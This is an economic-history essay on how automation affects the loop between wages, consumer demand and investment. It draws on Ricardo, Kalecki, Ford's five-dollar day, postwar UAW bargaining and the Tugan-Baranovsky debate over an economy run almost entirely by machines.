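# Automation and the Loop Between Capital, Labour and Mass Consumption

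## How wages, sales and investment depend on one another

In an industrial economy, most adults live by working for firms they do not own, and they spend most of their pay on things that firms make. Much of the money that owners pay in wages therefore returns to them as sales, in a circuit called the wage–consumption loop. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, disturbs this loop because a machine does the work but has no wage to spend. Economists have argued for two hundred years about how much that matters, and in particular about whether production could continue, and owners prosper, with few workers and few customers among ordinary people.

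The loop joins three dependencies. Capital needs workers, since a mill produces nothing without them. Sellers need mass consumers, meaning most households and not just a wealthy few. And people whom others need have bargaining power, because they can withhold their labour, custom or taxes until they get something in return. One of these dependencies can end while another remains. A factory that exports everything it makes depends on local workers but not on local shoppers, while a fully robotic factory making cheap telephones would depend on shoppers but not on workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects the three by arguing that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work, and that strikes and boycotts are among the ways they steer the economy.

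The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to people for their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 53.0 per cent for the United States in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), so it is not directly comparable with the figure of around 60 per cent for the whole economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century.

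Household consumption was 67.9 per cent of GDP in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025). The Bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of about $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Mass consumption must be smaller, since the total includes spending by rich households and spending paid for by pensions and dividends.

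A high consumption share does not mean the economy is healthy. The share reached 81.8 per cent in 1932, in the depths of the Depression, because investment had collapsed. It fell to 48.4 per cent in 1944, when the government was buying for the war. American industry ran at full capacity that year even though households bought less than half of its output, but it needed nearly every available worker.

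The propensity to consume is the fraction of an extra unit of income that a person or group spends. If a cleaner would spend 95 cents of an extra dollar and a shareholder 40 cents, then moving a dollar from the cleaner to the shareholder cuts consumption by 55 cents. Effective demand is what people both want and have the money to buy, so a hungry person with no money adds nothing to it.

### The dispute over unsold goods

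Say's law, after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, holds that production creates the income to buy its own output. Cloth that sells for £100 generates £100 in wages, profit and rent. Applied to machinery, the law implies that higher profits and lower prices automatically raise the demand for labour elsewhere in the economy, as Liu (2025) summarises it in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* Sismondi, early in the nineteenth century, and Hobson, towards its end, disagreed, arguing that goods go unsold when workers are poorly paid.

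Orthodox economists treated saving as another form of spending, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. In their view, savers lend their money at interest and borrowers invest it, so money not spent on bread pays people who build machines. John Maynard Keynes and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki each saw the same flaw in this argument. Firms decide how much to invest based on the profit they expect. In a depression they expect little, so nothing guarantees that one person's saving becomes another's order for machinery.

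David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the early nineteenth century, accepted that there would always be buyers for something, but still concluded that machines could hurt workers. He publicly changed his mind in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019, *Ricardo on machinery*). He explained that he had previously thought machinery good for every class, with some inconvenience while workers moved between trades.

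In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries. Over the year he sells the necessaries to his workmen for the £13,000 he pays them in wages. The men produce £15,000 of new goods, giving him a profit of £2,000, or 10 per cent of his capital. One year he has half the men build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. He takes his £2,000 profit as usual and still has £20,000 of capital. But he has only £5,500 left for wages, down from £13,000, and the men he can no longer pay are out of work.

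Ricardo expressed this as a difference between gross and net produce. In the example, gross produce, which supports the workers, falls from £15,000 to £7,500, while net produce, which goes to the owner, stays at £2,000. The owner has no reason to care about the fall in gross produce as long as net produce holds up. Unsold goods do not pile up either, because producers stop making what nobody can pay for. Farmers had supplied corn to the clothier, who passed it to his workmen. With fewer workmen he wants less corn, so the farmers move their capital into something people can pay for. Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machines "is not founded on prejudice and error".

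Economists continued to dispute how general this is. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, delivered in 1830, Nassau Senior accepted only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of wages. The first was Ricardo's, in which building the machine takes labour away from making workers' goods. The second was a machine that uses up more of those goods than it produces. Ricardo himself did not want to discourage machinery. He explained that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real ones arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings. Cheaper goods would let owners save more, and that new capital would in time hire people again. A country that resisted machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's workers. Capital kept at home had to employ some, because people must build and tend the machines. That need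 reflected the technology of his day, and further automation could weaken this reassurance more than any of his others.

### Kalecki's identity

Ricardo's capitalist pays his men £13,000 and sells them £13,000 of goods. The two sums cancel, and his £2,000 of profit consists of goods he can consume himself. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, derived a similar cancellation for a whole economy from Karl Marx's tables of how industries buy from one another.

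The assumptions are strict. There is no foreign trade and no government, stocks of unsold goods do not pile up, and workers spend everything they earn, so that their propensity to consume is 1. National income then adds up in two ways. As income, it is wages $W$ plus gross profits $P$ (gross meaning before any deduction for wear and tear). As spending, it is workers' consumption $C_w$, owners' consumption $C_k$ and investment $I$:

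$$W + P = C_w + C_k + I$$

Workers' consumption equals wages, so both drop out:

$$P = C_k + I$$

In Kalecki's profit equation, profits equal what owners consume plus what they invest. According to the Levy Economics Institute (2024), Jerome Levy derived an earlier profits equation in 1914. *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki*, a post on the blog heteconomist, repeats the usual summary that "workers spend what they get and capitalists get what they spend".

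The identity does not show whether owners' spending determines profits or profits determine spending. Kalecki thought this question crucial and argued that, within any short period, spending determines profits. Owners can decide how much to invest and consume next year, but not how much they will sell. This year's investment follows from earlier decisions, because building takes time, and owners adjust their own consumption to changes in profit only after a delay.

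Suppose wages are 60, and owners consume 10 and invest 30. Sales are 100 and profits are 40. Then automation cuts the wage bill to 20.

| | Wages (all spent) | Owners' consumption plus investment | Sales | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Wages fall, owners spend as before | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Wages fall, owners make up the gap | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

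In the middle row, sales fall by two-fifths, but owners as a group lose nothing because firms collect 40 less from workers and also pay them 40 less. This weakens the argument that employers must keep wages up to have customers, because employers taken together pay exactly as much in wages as they get back in sales to workers.

But layoffs affect individual owners differently, hurting a grocer while helping a maker of industrial robots. Kalecki divided the economy into firms that make investment goods, firms that make goods for owners, and firms that make goods for workers. The last group can profit only from sales to workers employed by the other two, because its own workers' spending just returns the wages it paid them. If wages are the same fraction of sales everywhere, profits in the workers'-goods industries fall from 24 to about 13 between the first row and the second, while profits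 in the other industries rise from 16 to about 27.

The figures also depend on prices staying constant. If competition pushed prices down in step with the wage bill, neither the labour share nor the quantity sold would fall, roughly as Say's law predicts.

It is less plausible that owners would go on spending 40 while two-fifths of their sales disappear, because a firm with idle machines has little reason to order more. Suppose investment halves to 15, with owners still consuming 10 and wages still a third of sales. Profits then drop to 25 and sales to 37.5, which further weakens the case for investing. Kalecki described this kind of slide in a growing economy. If equipment wears out at 6 per cent a year and owners slow the growth of their capital from 4 per cent to 2, gross investment falls from 10 per cent of the capital stock to 8, and the use of existing capacity eventually falls by a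 fifth. Owners who were already cautious will then cut further. Kalecki saw no reason why the economy must return to its old path. It might settle where investment only replaces what wears out. He also admitted that economists had no adequate theory of what determines investment over the long run.

In the bottom row there is no slump, and owners end up with twice the profit. They may still not reach this outcome, because they do not decide as a group how much to invest. Kalecki made this objection to Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist writer who held that capitalism could not keep growing without buyers from outside it, such as peasants, colonies or governments. She had treated investment as a decision of the capitalist class as a whole. Each firm looks at its own prospects, and when it buys a machine, most of the resulting profit goes to other firms.

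Kalecki did take her outside buyers seriously. A government adds to demand when it buys armaments with borrowed money or taxes on owners, but if it taxes workers instead, its spending mostly replaces theirs. When Kalecki put the government and foreign trade back into his equation, a budget deficit and an export surplus each added to profits, and saving by workers reduced them. A state can therefore replace part of the demand lost with wages by buying things itself or giving households money to spend.

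Without such help, owners have to spend 80 on consumption and investment, and it becomes seriously difficult to see what they would buy. At first they consume a quarter of their profits. If they kept to that proportion, they would consume 20 and have to invest 60, so three-fifths of output would be new plant and equipment while workers bought only a fifth. If investment stayed at 30, owners would have to consume 50, five times as much as before. Factories that make cheap shoes also cannot quickly switch to making yachts or turbines, and until they do, extra spending by owners will partly raise prices.

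Total output in that economy is the same as before automation, but workers' purchases have fallen from 60 to 20 per cent of sales. A boycott therefore threatens much less revenue, and a strike may threaten much less production. Kalecki's equation has no term for the influence people have through boycotts and strikes, and they could lose most of it without any sign in total sales.

The arithmetic also sets no upper limit on investment. Machines could be used largely to make more machines, and the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that an economy could grow this way with hardly any workers. Whether owners would spend 80 out of every 100, and on what, depends on who they are, what they want and what else they could do with the money.

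## Ford's five-dollar day and the postwar wage bargain

Kalecki's arithmetic describes employers as a group, but the best-known story about wages and customers concerns a single employer, Henry Ford. In the popular telling, he paid his workers well so that they could buy his cars. *The Coming Robot Reckoning* (2016), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, applies the story to robots. It argues that a world of rich robot owners and a vast underclass is unlikely, because the owners would have few customers if most people were too poor to buy anything.

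On 5 January 1914, the Ford Motor Company announced a minimum of $5 a day for qualifying workers, more than double the previous rate of about $2.34, and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. Half of the $5 counted as wages. The company called the rest a share of profits and paid it only to workers whose efficiency and home life met its standards, according to SUNY Press' *The Five Dollar Day*.

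*Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) describes how 150 inspectors visited workers' homes to check on their conduct. A man could lose his share for heavy drinking, gambling, untidiness or failing to put money regularly into a savings account. An employer who wanted workers to spend their wages on his cars would hardly have punished them for not saving.

### Why Ford doubled pay

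In 1910 about two-thirds of Ford's workers were foremen or skilled mechanics, who shaped and fitted parts from outside workshops. By 1913 the company made only the Model T, used single-purpose machines and had begun to install moving assembly lines. Most jobs were now dull and exhausting, and consisted of a few movements that a man could master in five to ten minutes. One labourer predicted that if he put on nut number 86 for another 86 days, he would end up as nut number 86 in the asylum.

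Men left in enormous numbers. About 7,300 went in March 1913 alone, and 71 per cent of those simply stopped turning up. Annual turnover is the number of people who leave in a year as a percentage of the average workforce. Raff and Summers give these figures:

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers leaving | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Annual turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |

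Absenteeism also fell, from 10 per cent of the workforce on 6 October 1913 to 2.5 per cent on the same date a year later.

Ford did not need to pay $5 a day to fill the jobs, because men were already queueing outside the factory in 1913. A week after Ford announced the new wage, 12,000 men came in a blizzard, and the police turned a fire hose on them. Raff and Summers conclude that the episode supports the theory of efficiency wages, which holds that paying above the going rate can earn an employer more than it costs, for example because workers with a good job to lose stay longer and work harder.

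Productivity rose. By one contemporary estimate, Ford made 15 per cent more cars a day in 1914 than in 1913, with 14 per cent fewer workers and shorter hours. Raff and Summers used regressions that allowed for the season and the existing trend, and estimated the increase at between 40 and 70 per cent. The labour cost of a Model T chassis rose from $17.03 in December 1913 to $24.39 a year later, much less than pay rose, while the total cost of a chassis fell. Profits grew from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914.

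It is harder to say how much of this the pay rise caused. New machinery was arriving at the same time. In October 1913 Ford had already raised wages by 15 per cent and stopped foremen from sacking men at will. Detroit then went into a recession, which made workers less willing to leave their jobs and may explain up to half of the fall in turnover.

The savings on training were also small. If each new man cost $30 to train, about a week's pay, lower turnover saved roughly 16 cents per worker per day, or 6 per cent of the cost of the scheme. This estimate leaves out the other ways high turnover disrupted production, but much of the gain must have come from faster work. One foreman recalled that the managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines".

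Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, later rejected efficiency wages as an explanation and argued that Ford was sharing profits with his workers under the threat of collective action. The company had a great deal to share, since its profits in 1912 exceeded the value of its tangible assets. The assembly line had also made collective action a greater threat, because each man depended on the man before him and a small group that slowed down could hold up the whole factory. If Raff is right, the machines strengthened the bargaining power of Ford's workers, because the line still needed a person at every station.

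### Could the workers have bought the cars?

Ford had about 14,000 workers when he announced the pay rise, and the factory had made 248,307 cars in 1913. If every worker had bought a new car every year, they would have taken 5.6 per cent of that output. At the 1914 price of $550, those cars would have brought in $7.7 million. Ford expected the rise to cost $10 million in its first year. Sales to his workers would therefore not have covered it, even if the cars had cost nothing to make and no worker could have afforded one on the old wage.

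A car every year is also far too many for someone on $5 a day, since each one cost 110 days' pay. If each worker instead bought one every five years, Ford would have sold them 2,800 cars a year for about $1.5 million. His profits had recently been 31 per cent of sales, so he would have earned roughly $480,000, or 5 cents for each extra dollar of pay. To recover the full $10 million at that margin, he would have needed each worker to buy about four cars a year.

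Nearly all of Ford's customers worked for other employers or for themselves. He reached them by cutting the price of the Model T from $950 in 1910 to $550 in 1914 and $360 in 1917. His business depended on mass consumption, and therefore on the earnings of farmers and other companies' employees, over which he had almost no influence.

### One employer and all employers

The result changes when every employer raises pay at once. In a hypothetical economy of 100 identical firms, each firm has sales of $100 million, pays $60 million in wages and keeps $40 million as profit. As in Kalecki's simplest case, workers spend everything they earn. Owners' total spending on consumption and investment stays at $4 billion, so total profits must also stay at $4 billion. There are idle workers and machines, prices stay the same, and each firm gets an equal share of all sales.

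Now some firms raise pay by about 13 per cent, so that 68 cents of each dollar of their sales goes to wages and 32 cents to profit.

| Firms that raise pay | Sales per firm | Profit of a firm that raises pay | Profit of a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | – | $40m |
| One | $100.2m | $32.1m | $40.1m |
| 99 | $124.7m | $39.9m | $49.9m |
| All 100 | $125m | $40m | – |

A firm that raises pay alone loses a fifth of its profit. Its workers spend nearly all of the extra money elsewhere, so the lost profit goes in small amounts to the other 99 firms. When all 100 firms raise pay, sales rise by a quarter and profits stay the same. Workers are better off because more of them have jobs and each hour pays more. Owners also gain if busier factories lead them to order more machines, since investment adds to profits.

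The table also shows why employers rarely pay the higher wage voluntarily. When every other firm pays it, a firm that keeps to the old wage makes $49.9 million instead of $40 million. Each firm would like the others to pay well. Economists have since formally modelled the same conflict for firms whose laid-off workers are other firms' customers.

A general pay rise can cost more than this. If factories are already running at full capacity, the extra spending raises prices. By Kalecki's equation, total profits fall if workers save some of the money or spend it on imports, or if owners respond to the thinner margin on each sale by investing less.

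### Wages as national policy

In 1935, during the Depression, Congress wrote a version of this argument into Section 1 of the National Labor Relations Act. It declared that employers organised as large corporations had more bargaining power than their employees, many of whom were not free to organise. Congress said this inequality made depressions worse by holding down wages and workers' purchasing power, and that it prevented competing firms and industries from settling on stable wages. The Act protected the right to form unions and bargain collectively.

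Congress also had a legal motive for describing low wages as a national economic problem, because its authority to pass the Act rested on its power over interstate commerce. But the remedy fits the problem in the table, because a union that represents workers throughout an industry can stop any one firm from gaining by paying less.

The United Auto Workers (UAW) tried to use this power after the Second World War. In November 1945 about 320,000 workers at General Motors began a 113-day strike. Walter Reuther, who led the union's dealings with the company, demanded a 30 per cent pay rise with no increase in the price of cars. The second condition mattered because higher prices would offset some of the purchasing power created by the pay rise.

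In 1950 General Motors and the UAW signed a five-year contract that became known as the Treaty of Detroit. Pay would rise with the cost of living, and also each year by an "annual improvement factor" meant to give workers a share of productivity growth. The company agreed to pensions, health benefits and longer holidays. In return it got five years without the threat of an annual strike, and the union gave up its right to bargain over some of the company's decisions. Ford and Chrysler soon signed similar contracts, and other industries used them as a model.

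If prices rise by 3 per cent in a year and output per hour by 2 per cent, pay linked to both rises by 5 per cent. The labour cost of each car then rises by about 3 per cent, the same as prices, so the labour share does not change and workers can buy about 2 per cent more.

This works only while pay keeps pace with productivity, and the contract covered only people who still had jobs. In its own report on automation, the UAW expected one man to do the work of at least five. In *Automation*, an article in a Trotskyist magazine, Robins (1955) pointed out that the union's plan to share the gains equally offered little to the four who were no longer needed. Robins added that a union gets its strength from its members in the plants, and that automation was reducing their number.

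In *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America* (2007), the economists Frank Levy and Peter Temin gave much of the credit for the widely shared growth of the postwar decades to strong unions, bargaining on the Detroit pattern, progressive taxes and a high minimum wage. The United States moved away from all of these from about 1980, and pay became much more unequal. Levy and Temin accepted that technology and foreign trade also affected pay, but argued that these institutions shaped how large those effects were.

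Timing alone cannot prove them right. American manufacturers had few foreign rivals in 1950, and gains are easier to share when productivity is growing fast and customers have few alternatives. But workers got a cost-of-living clause because they could shut down General Motors, not because the technology of the 1950s required one. The labour share has fallen since unions lost much of that power.

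### Robots, union dues and a right to an income

Time's *Automation* reported that in 1955 Reuther told a committee of Congress about an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He warned of mass unemployment from automation if the government did not plan ahead. The steel executive Benjamin Fairless called such warnings "vicious propaganda". He argued that if carmakers still used the tools of 1908, a 1955 car would cost more than $65,000 and hardly anyone would have a job making cars, roads or tyres.

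Ford's early history supports Fairless. The company grew from 450 employees in 1908 to about 14,000 in 1913 as its methods improved and its prices fell. But such growth depends on people wanting many more cars as they get cheaper, and the effect must weaken once most households have a car.

The most famous remark of the period is supposedly Reuther's. In the usual telling, Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, was showing him round an automated factory in the 1960s and asked how Reuther would get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asked in return how Ford would get them to buy his cars.

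O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, traced the story to a union conference on automation in November 1954. Reuther said he had a conversation like this in the early 1950s, but he described the other man only as a company official or one of the management people, and never claimed that it was Henry Ford II. The exchange may well have happened, though the evidence for it comes from Reuther himself.

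Reuther's reply fails as an argument against automating one factory, for the same reason the story about the five-dollar day fails. Ford could replace every worker in the building and lose very few sales, as long as other companies kept employing people. The reply is stronger if all companies automate. The official's question about dues applied even to a single plant, since robots do not join unions or strike, and Reuther had no answer to it.

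Ten years later a group of American writers, academics and activists decided that wages could no longer distribute income. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) had 26 members, including the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling. In March 1964 they sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation". They used "cybernation" to mean the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which they thought would make almost unlimited production possible with less and less human labour.

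The committee argued that most people had a claim on goods only through a job. People without work became "minimum consumers", so firms did not produce the goods these people would have bought, and other workers lost their jobs. The committee therefore called the link between jobs and income "the main brake" on automated production. Reuther wanted to keep wages high enough to buy the output, but the committee wanted every individual and family to have an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

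*The Triple Revolution* proposed public works, up to a million new homes a year, training for an extra 100,000 teachers annually and government licences to control the speed of automation during the transition. Two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought these measures belonged to the old economy of scarcity. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted most of the analysis but held that capitalism could not resolve the conflict.

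The committee expected the problem to get worse quickly. Official unemployment had been at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the 1960s, and the committee believed the true number of people who wanted work was over 8 million, twice the official count. It estimated that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962. The committee expected no significant private-sector job creation in the coming years if automation spread to services. It foresaw "unprecedented economic and social disorder" without radical measures.

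Instead, employment grew rapidly. By August 1964, when Congress set up a commission to study automation, unemployment was down to about 5 per cent and still falling, according to The New York Review of Books. It dropped below 4 per cent in 1966. Private employers did most of the hiring, and the number of Americans in work more than doubled over the next sixty years, from 69 million in 1964.

The committee's evidence that cybernation was speeding up productivity covered only 1961 to 1963, which was too short a period. The economy was then recovering from a recession, when output per hour often jumps. In the 1970s productivity growth slowed. The committee had also doubted that demand could grow fast enough to employ everyone, but a large tax cut in 1964 gave households and firms more to spend.

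The boom depended partly on government demand. The committee had argued that military and space spending, then about a tenth of national output, was holding unemployment down, and it thought this spending might soon fall. Instead, the Vietnam War increased military spending. Much of that money reached households as pay for soldiers and factory workers, so the link between jobs and income survived.

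## Tugan-Baranovsky's economy with one worker, and Soviet industrialisation

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, like Reuther, thought that automated factories would stall unless ordinary people had money to spend. Some sixty years earlier, Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had argued that firms could still sell all they made even if machines replaced almost every worker and ordinary people stopped buying things altogether. This was the earliest full argument for closed-loop production, in which output goes mainly into further production and the owners' consumption, with little or no human labour.

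Tugan-Baranovsky came from the province of Kharkov, in what is now Ukraine, and spent six months of 1892 in London, reading official reports in the library of the British Museum to find out why English industry kept falling into crises. His dissertation on the subject appeared in Russian in 1894, but according to Allisson's *Tugan‑Baranovsky and the West*, it became known mainly abroad, through a German edition of 1901 and a French one of 1913. Keynes later expressed strong sympathy with a school of writers on crises and called Tugan-Baranovsky the first and most original of them.

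### Marx's two departments

Tugan-Baranovsky started from tables in the second volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*. Marx divided all production into two departments. Department I makes means of production, such as machines, coal, iron and raw cotton, which firms use up in making other goods. Department II makes means of consumption, such as bread and shirts. Firms in both departments need machines and materials from Department I, and people in both need bread and shirts from Department II. The two departments therefore have to trade, and everything sells only if their sizes are in the right proportion to each other.

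Economists from Adam Smith onwards tended to overlook Department I, because they treated the value of a year's output as if it all turned into wages, profits and rent. Tugan-Baranovsky thought this had misled the English economist John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that when owners save part of their profits, the savings go to hire workers, who consume exactly what the owners have given up. But owners also spend their savings on machines, which workers don't consume.

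*Studien zur Theorie und Geschichte der Handelskrisen in England* (Tugan-Baranowsky, 1901) compares numerical examples of two economies that start with the same total output. In one, owners consume all their profits and the economy does not grow. In the other, they consume half their profits and invest the rest. Tugan-Baranovsky split Marx's second department into goods for workers and goods for owners.

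| | Owners consume all profits | Owners invest half: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of production | 1,440 | 1,680 | 1,960 | 2,287 |
| Goods for workers | 720 | 840 | 980 | 1,143 |
| Goods for owners | 720 | 360 | 420 | 490 |
| All consumer goods | 1,440 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,633 |
| Total output | 2,880 | 2,880 | 3,360 | 3,920 |

In year 1 the investing owners make a profit of 720. They spend 360 on themselves, 240 on extra machines and materials, and 120 on extra goods for the workers who will run the larger economy in year 2. By then this economy produces a sixth more in total than the stationary one but slightly fewer consumer goods, and firms sell everything they make. Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that total demand in a capitalist economy does not depend on how much people consume.

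The table supports less than Tugan-Baranovsky wanted to show. Output of consumer goods falls only once, when owners start to invest, then grows by a sixth every year and by year 3 exceeds its level in the stationary economy. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, reviewed the book in *Theories of Crises* (Kautsky, 1902). According to Luxemburg, he objected that Tugan-Baranovsky had based his argument on a moment of transition with no practical importance. The table also shows only the owners giving up consumption. Output of workers' goods rises from the start, so the table does not describe an economy that is becoming less dependent on workers.

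### An economy with one worker

Tugan-Baranovsky later drew up a table in which total wages fall by a quarter every year, and in *Theoretical Foundations of Marxism* (1905) he imagined machines replacing every worker but one. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes the passage at length. The remaining worker runs all the machinery and uses it to make new machines and consumer goods for the owners. Tugan-Baranovsky wrote that "the working class will disappear" but that firms would have no more trouble selling their products than before. If the owners wanted to consume less and accumulate faster, they could mine coal and iron just to mine more coal and iron the following year, until the deposits ran out.

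Tugan-Baranovsky reasoned that machines need upkeep just as workers do. A firm that replaces a weaver with a power loom stops paying for the weaver's bread and starts paying for the loom, its coal and its lubricating oil. Demand shifts to different goods, but total demand need not fall. He classed wheat for workers, oats for horses and coal for boilers together as things firms supply because production requires them. Firms will stop supplying the wheat once machines do the work more cheaply.

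A small example with two departments shows that the accounts can balance while mass consumption keeps falling. Workers spend all their wages within the year, machines and materials last one year, and prices stay the same. Automation cuts total wages from 60 to 40 and then to 20.

| Year | Department | Machines and materials used | Wages | Profits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I (means of production) | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 |
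| 1 | II (consumer goods) | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 |
| 2 | I (means of production) | 90 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| 2 | II (consumer goods) | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | I (means of production) | 153 | 17 | 85 | 255 |
| 3 | II (consumer goods) | 27 | 3 | 15 | 45 |

In year 1, workers buy 60 of the 80 consumer goods and owners buy the other 20. Firms buy 100 of machines and materials to replace what they have used up, and owners spend the rest of their profits on another 20 to expand. Together these purchases take everything Department I has made, and the two departments use the 120 in year 2. In year 2, workers buy 40 consumer goods and owners 20, and owners invest 60. In year 3, workers buy 20 and owners 25, and owners invest 75. Each year the owners' consumption and new investment add up to their profits, as Kalecki's identity requires.

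Total output grows from 200 to 300, while workers' purchases fall from 30 per cent of it to less than 7 per cent. Consumption drops every year, so Kautsky's point about a single moment of transition does not apply here.

The example works only if machines produce more than they use up. Otherwise the economy shrinks, however little anyone consumes. Owners also have to keep expanding. If in year 3 they only replaced what they had used, they would buy 180 of the 255 machines and materials for sale. The other 75, a quarter of the year's output, would go unsold.

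### Whether the accounts can balance

Critics accused Tugan-Baranovsky of describing an economy that could not exist, that no owner would want to run, and whose output would be worthless. They often treated these charges as one, although an economy could easily exist and still be pointless.

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Luxemburg attacked the accounts themselves. She took one of Marx's tables and let technology improve, so that spending on machines and materials rose from five times the wage bill to six, seven and eight times. Firms then ran short of machines and materials by 16 in the second year, 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth. Each year they also had unsold consumer goods worth the same amount.

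The two figures match because firms have made too much of one thing and too little of another. If the owners of bakeries had invested their savings in machine works a year earlier, they would have avoided both the surplus and the shortage. Luxemburg objected that the bakers' surplus already exists as bread, which nobody can turn into a lathe. This is an obstacle in any given year, but it does not rule out an economy in which owners see the change coming and let Department II shrink, as in the example above.

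Tugan-Baranovsky himself thought such mismatches caused crises. Suppose farmers grow too much corn. Its price falls so far that they earn less in total, so they buy less cloth. The price of cloth then falls too, although the weavers made no mistake, and credit spreads the trouble further. A surplus of corn can therefore look like a surplus of everything. He did not expect capitalism to avoid this, because each firm plans alone.

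Bukharin, a leading theorist of the Bolshevik party, called Tugan-Baranovsky's economy a mad utopia but accepted that its accounts would balance. If coal and iron served only to produce each other, he wrote, there could never be too much of both at once, because too much iron would mean too little coal. The mathematician John von Neumann gave a more general argument in 1937, in a model where an economy puts its whole surplus back into production and grows at a steady rate for ever. Workers' food enters that model as one input among others, so the charge that Tugan-Baranovsky's economy is inconsistent fails.

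Luxemburg's better argument was that a balanced table proves very little. She wrote that this kind of growth can continue as long "as ink and paper do not run out". Tugan-Baranovsky had shown what owners would need to buy for everything to sell, and then treated the sums as evidence that they would buy it. A more recent article, *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* (2007), interprets him in Keynesian terms, as claiming that rising investment may always make up for missing consumer demand. It may, but the arithmetic does not show why owners would order the machines.

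Tugan-Baranovsky offered some evidence from real economies. Mining and machine-building were growing faster than consumer industries in all the industrial countries, and consumer goods were a shrinking share of Britain's exports. Kautsky called the conclusion he drew from this an illusion, natural to someone who looked only at the old industrial countries. A peasant household once grew flax, made the linen and wore it. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms helped make a single shirt, including those that made the rails and steam engines that carried the cotton to port. If Britain makes the engines and another country makes the shirts, British engine-making can seem unrelated to shirts.

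This rebuts the evidence from Britain, but it does not apply to the economy with one worker, which has no foreign customers and makes consumer goods only for its owners.

### Motive and worth

Luxemburg also asked for whose sake the owners keep expanding. They seem to build machines to build more machines, which she compared to a merry-go-round in thin air. They cannot be expanding for their own consumption, because they expand with the profits they choose not to consume, and they are not doing it to feed more workers.

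Tugan-Baranovsky thought competition explained why capitalism pursues production for its own sake. An owner who consumes all his profits falls behind one who reinvests them, so owners too become, in a sense, servants of production. He regarded this as the fundamental contradiction of capitalism, and contrasted it with slavery and feudalism, where production at least served the ruling class's consumption.

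The explanation works well enough for an individual owner. A maker of mining drills invests because he expects coal companies to buy drills, and if they do, he becomes rich. He does not need to ask what the coal is for. But most of his wealth consists of machines that are valuable only while other owners plan to expand, so a loss of confidence could start the kind of slide in investment that Kalecki described. Households have to eat every week, whereas firms can put off buying a drill for years, so an economy that sells mostly to investors is likely to be less stable than one that sells mostly to households. Luxemburg's question exposes this weakness but does not show that the economy is impossible. A sole owner or a government that gave all the orders would not depend on anyone else's confidence, though it would still need a purpose of its own, such as military power or greater consumption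 later.

Bukharin's main objection was that machines always make particular products. When factories that make machines expand, textile mills get more looms and produce much more cloth with fewer workers. Tugan-Baranovsky had counted the coal and oil the machines used but did not account for the cloth. In an economy with one worker, there would be a "Mont Blanc" of consumer goods, far more than the owners could use, and firms would collapse for lack of buyers. If coal and iron served only to produce coal and iron, the last worker's labour would have no more economic meaning than spitting at the ceiling.

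Bukharin found support for this in Tugan-Baranovsky's own theory of value. Tugan-Baranovsky had accepted the Austrian school's doctrine that means of production get their value from the consumer goods they help to make. On that view, coal that will never help to make a shirt or anything else people use is worth nothing.

This argument works against coal mined only to mine coal, which would be useless even to the mine's owner. It is much weaker against the economy with one worker, because that economy still produces for its owners, who get 25 of the 45 consumer goods in year 3 of the example. The economy would be worthless to the people it had dismissed, but they would no longer have any say in what it made. The owners also don't have to pile up unwanted cloth, since they can order fewer looms and more of whatever they want. Bukharin also considered only consumer goods and machines that lead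 to consumer goods. Guns and tanks are neither, and governments can want almost any number of them.

He also argued that firms must hire people to supply the extra coal and oil that the machine uses, and that those people buy bread. This was plainly true in 1925, but it depends on technology, so present-day automated factories are a better guide to how far it still holds.

### Feldman's growth model

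Luxemburg and Bukharin both expected a socialist economy to devote an even larger share of its labour to making means of production than a capitalist one. Luxemburg argued that a capitalist buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves, whereas a socialist society should build any machine that saves more labour than it takes to make. Suppose a machine takes 100 days to build and saves 150 days of work, and workers receive half the value of what they produce. The capitalist would save wages worth only 75 days, so he would not build it.

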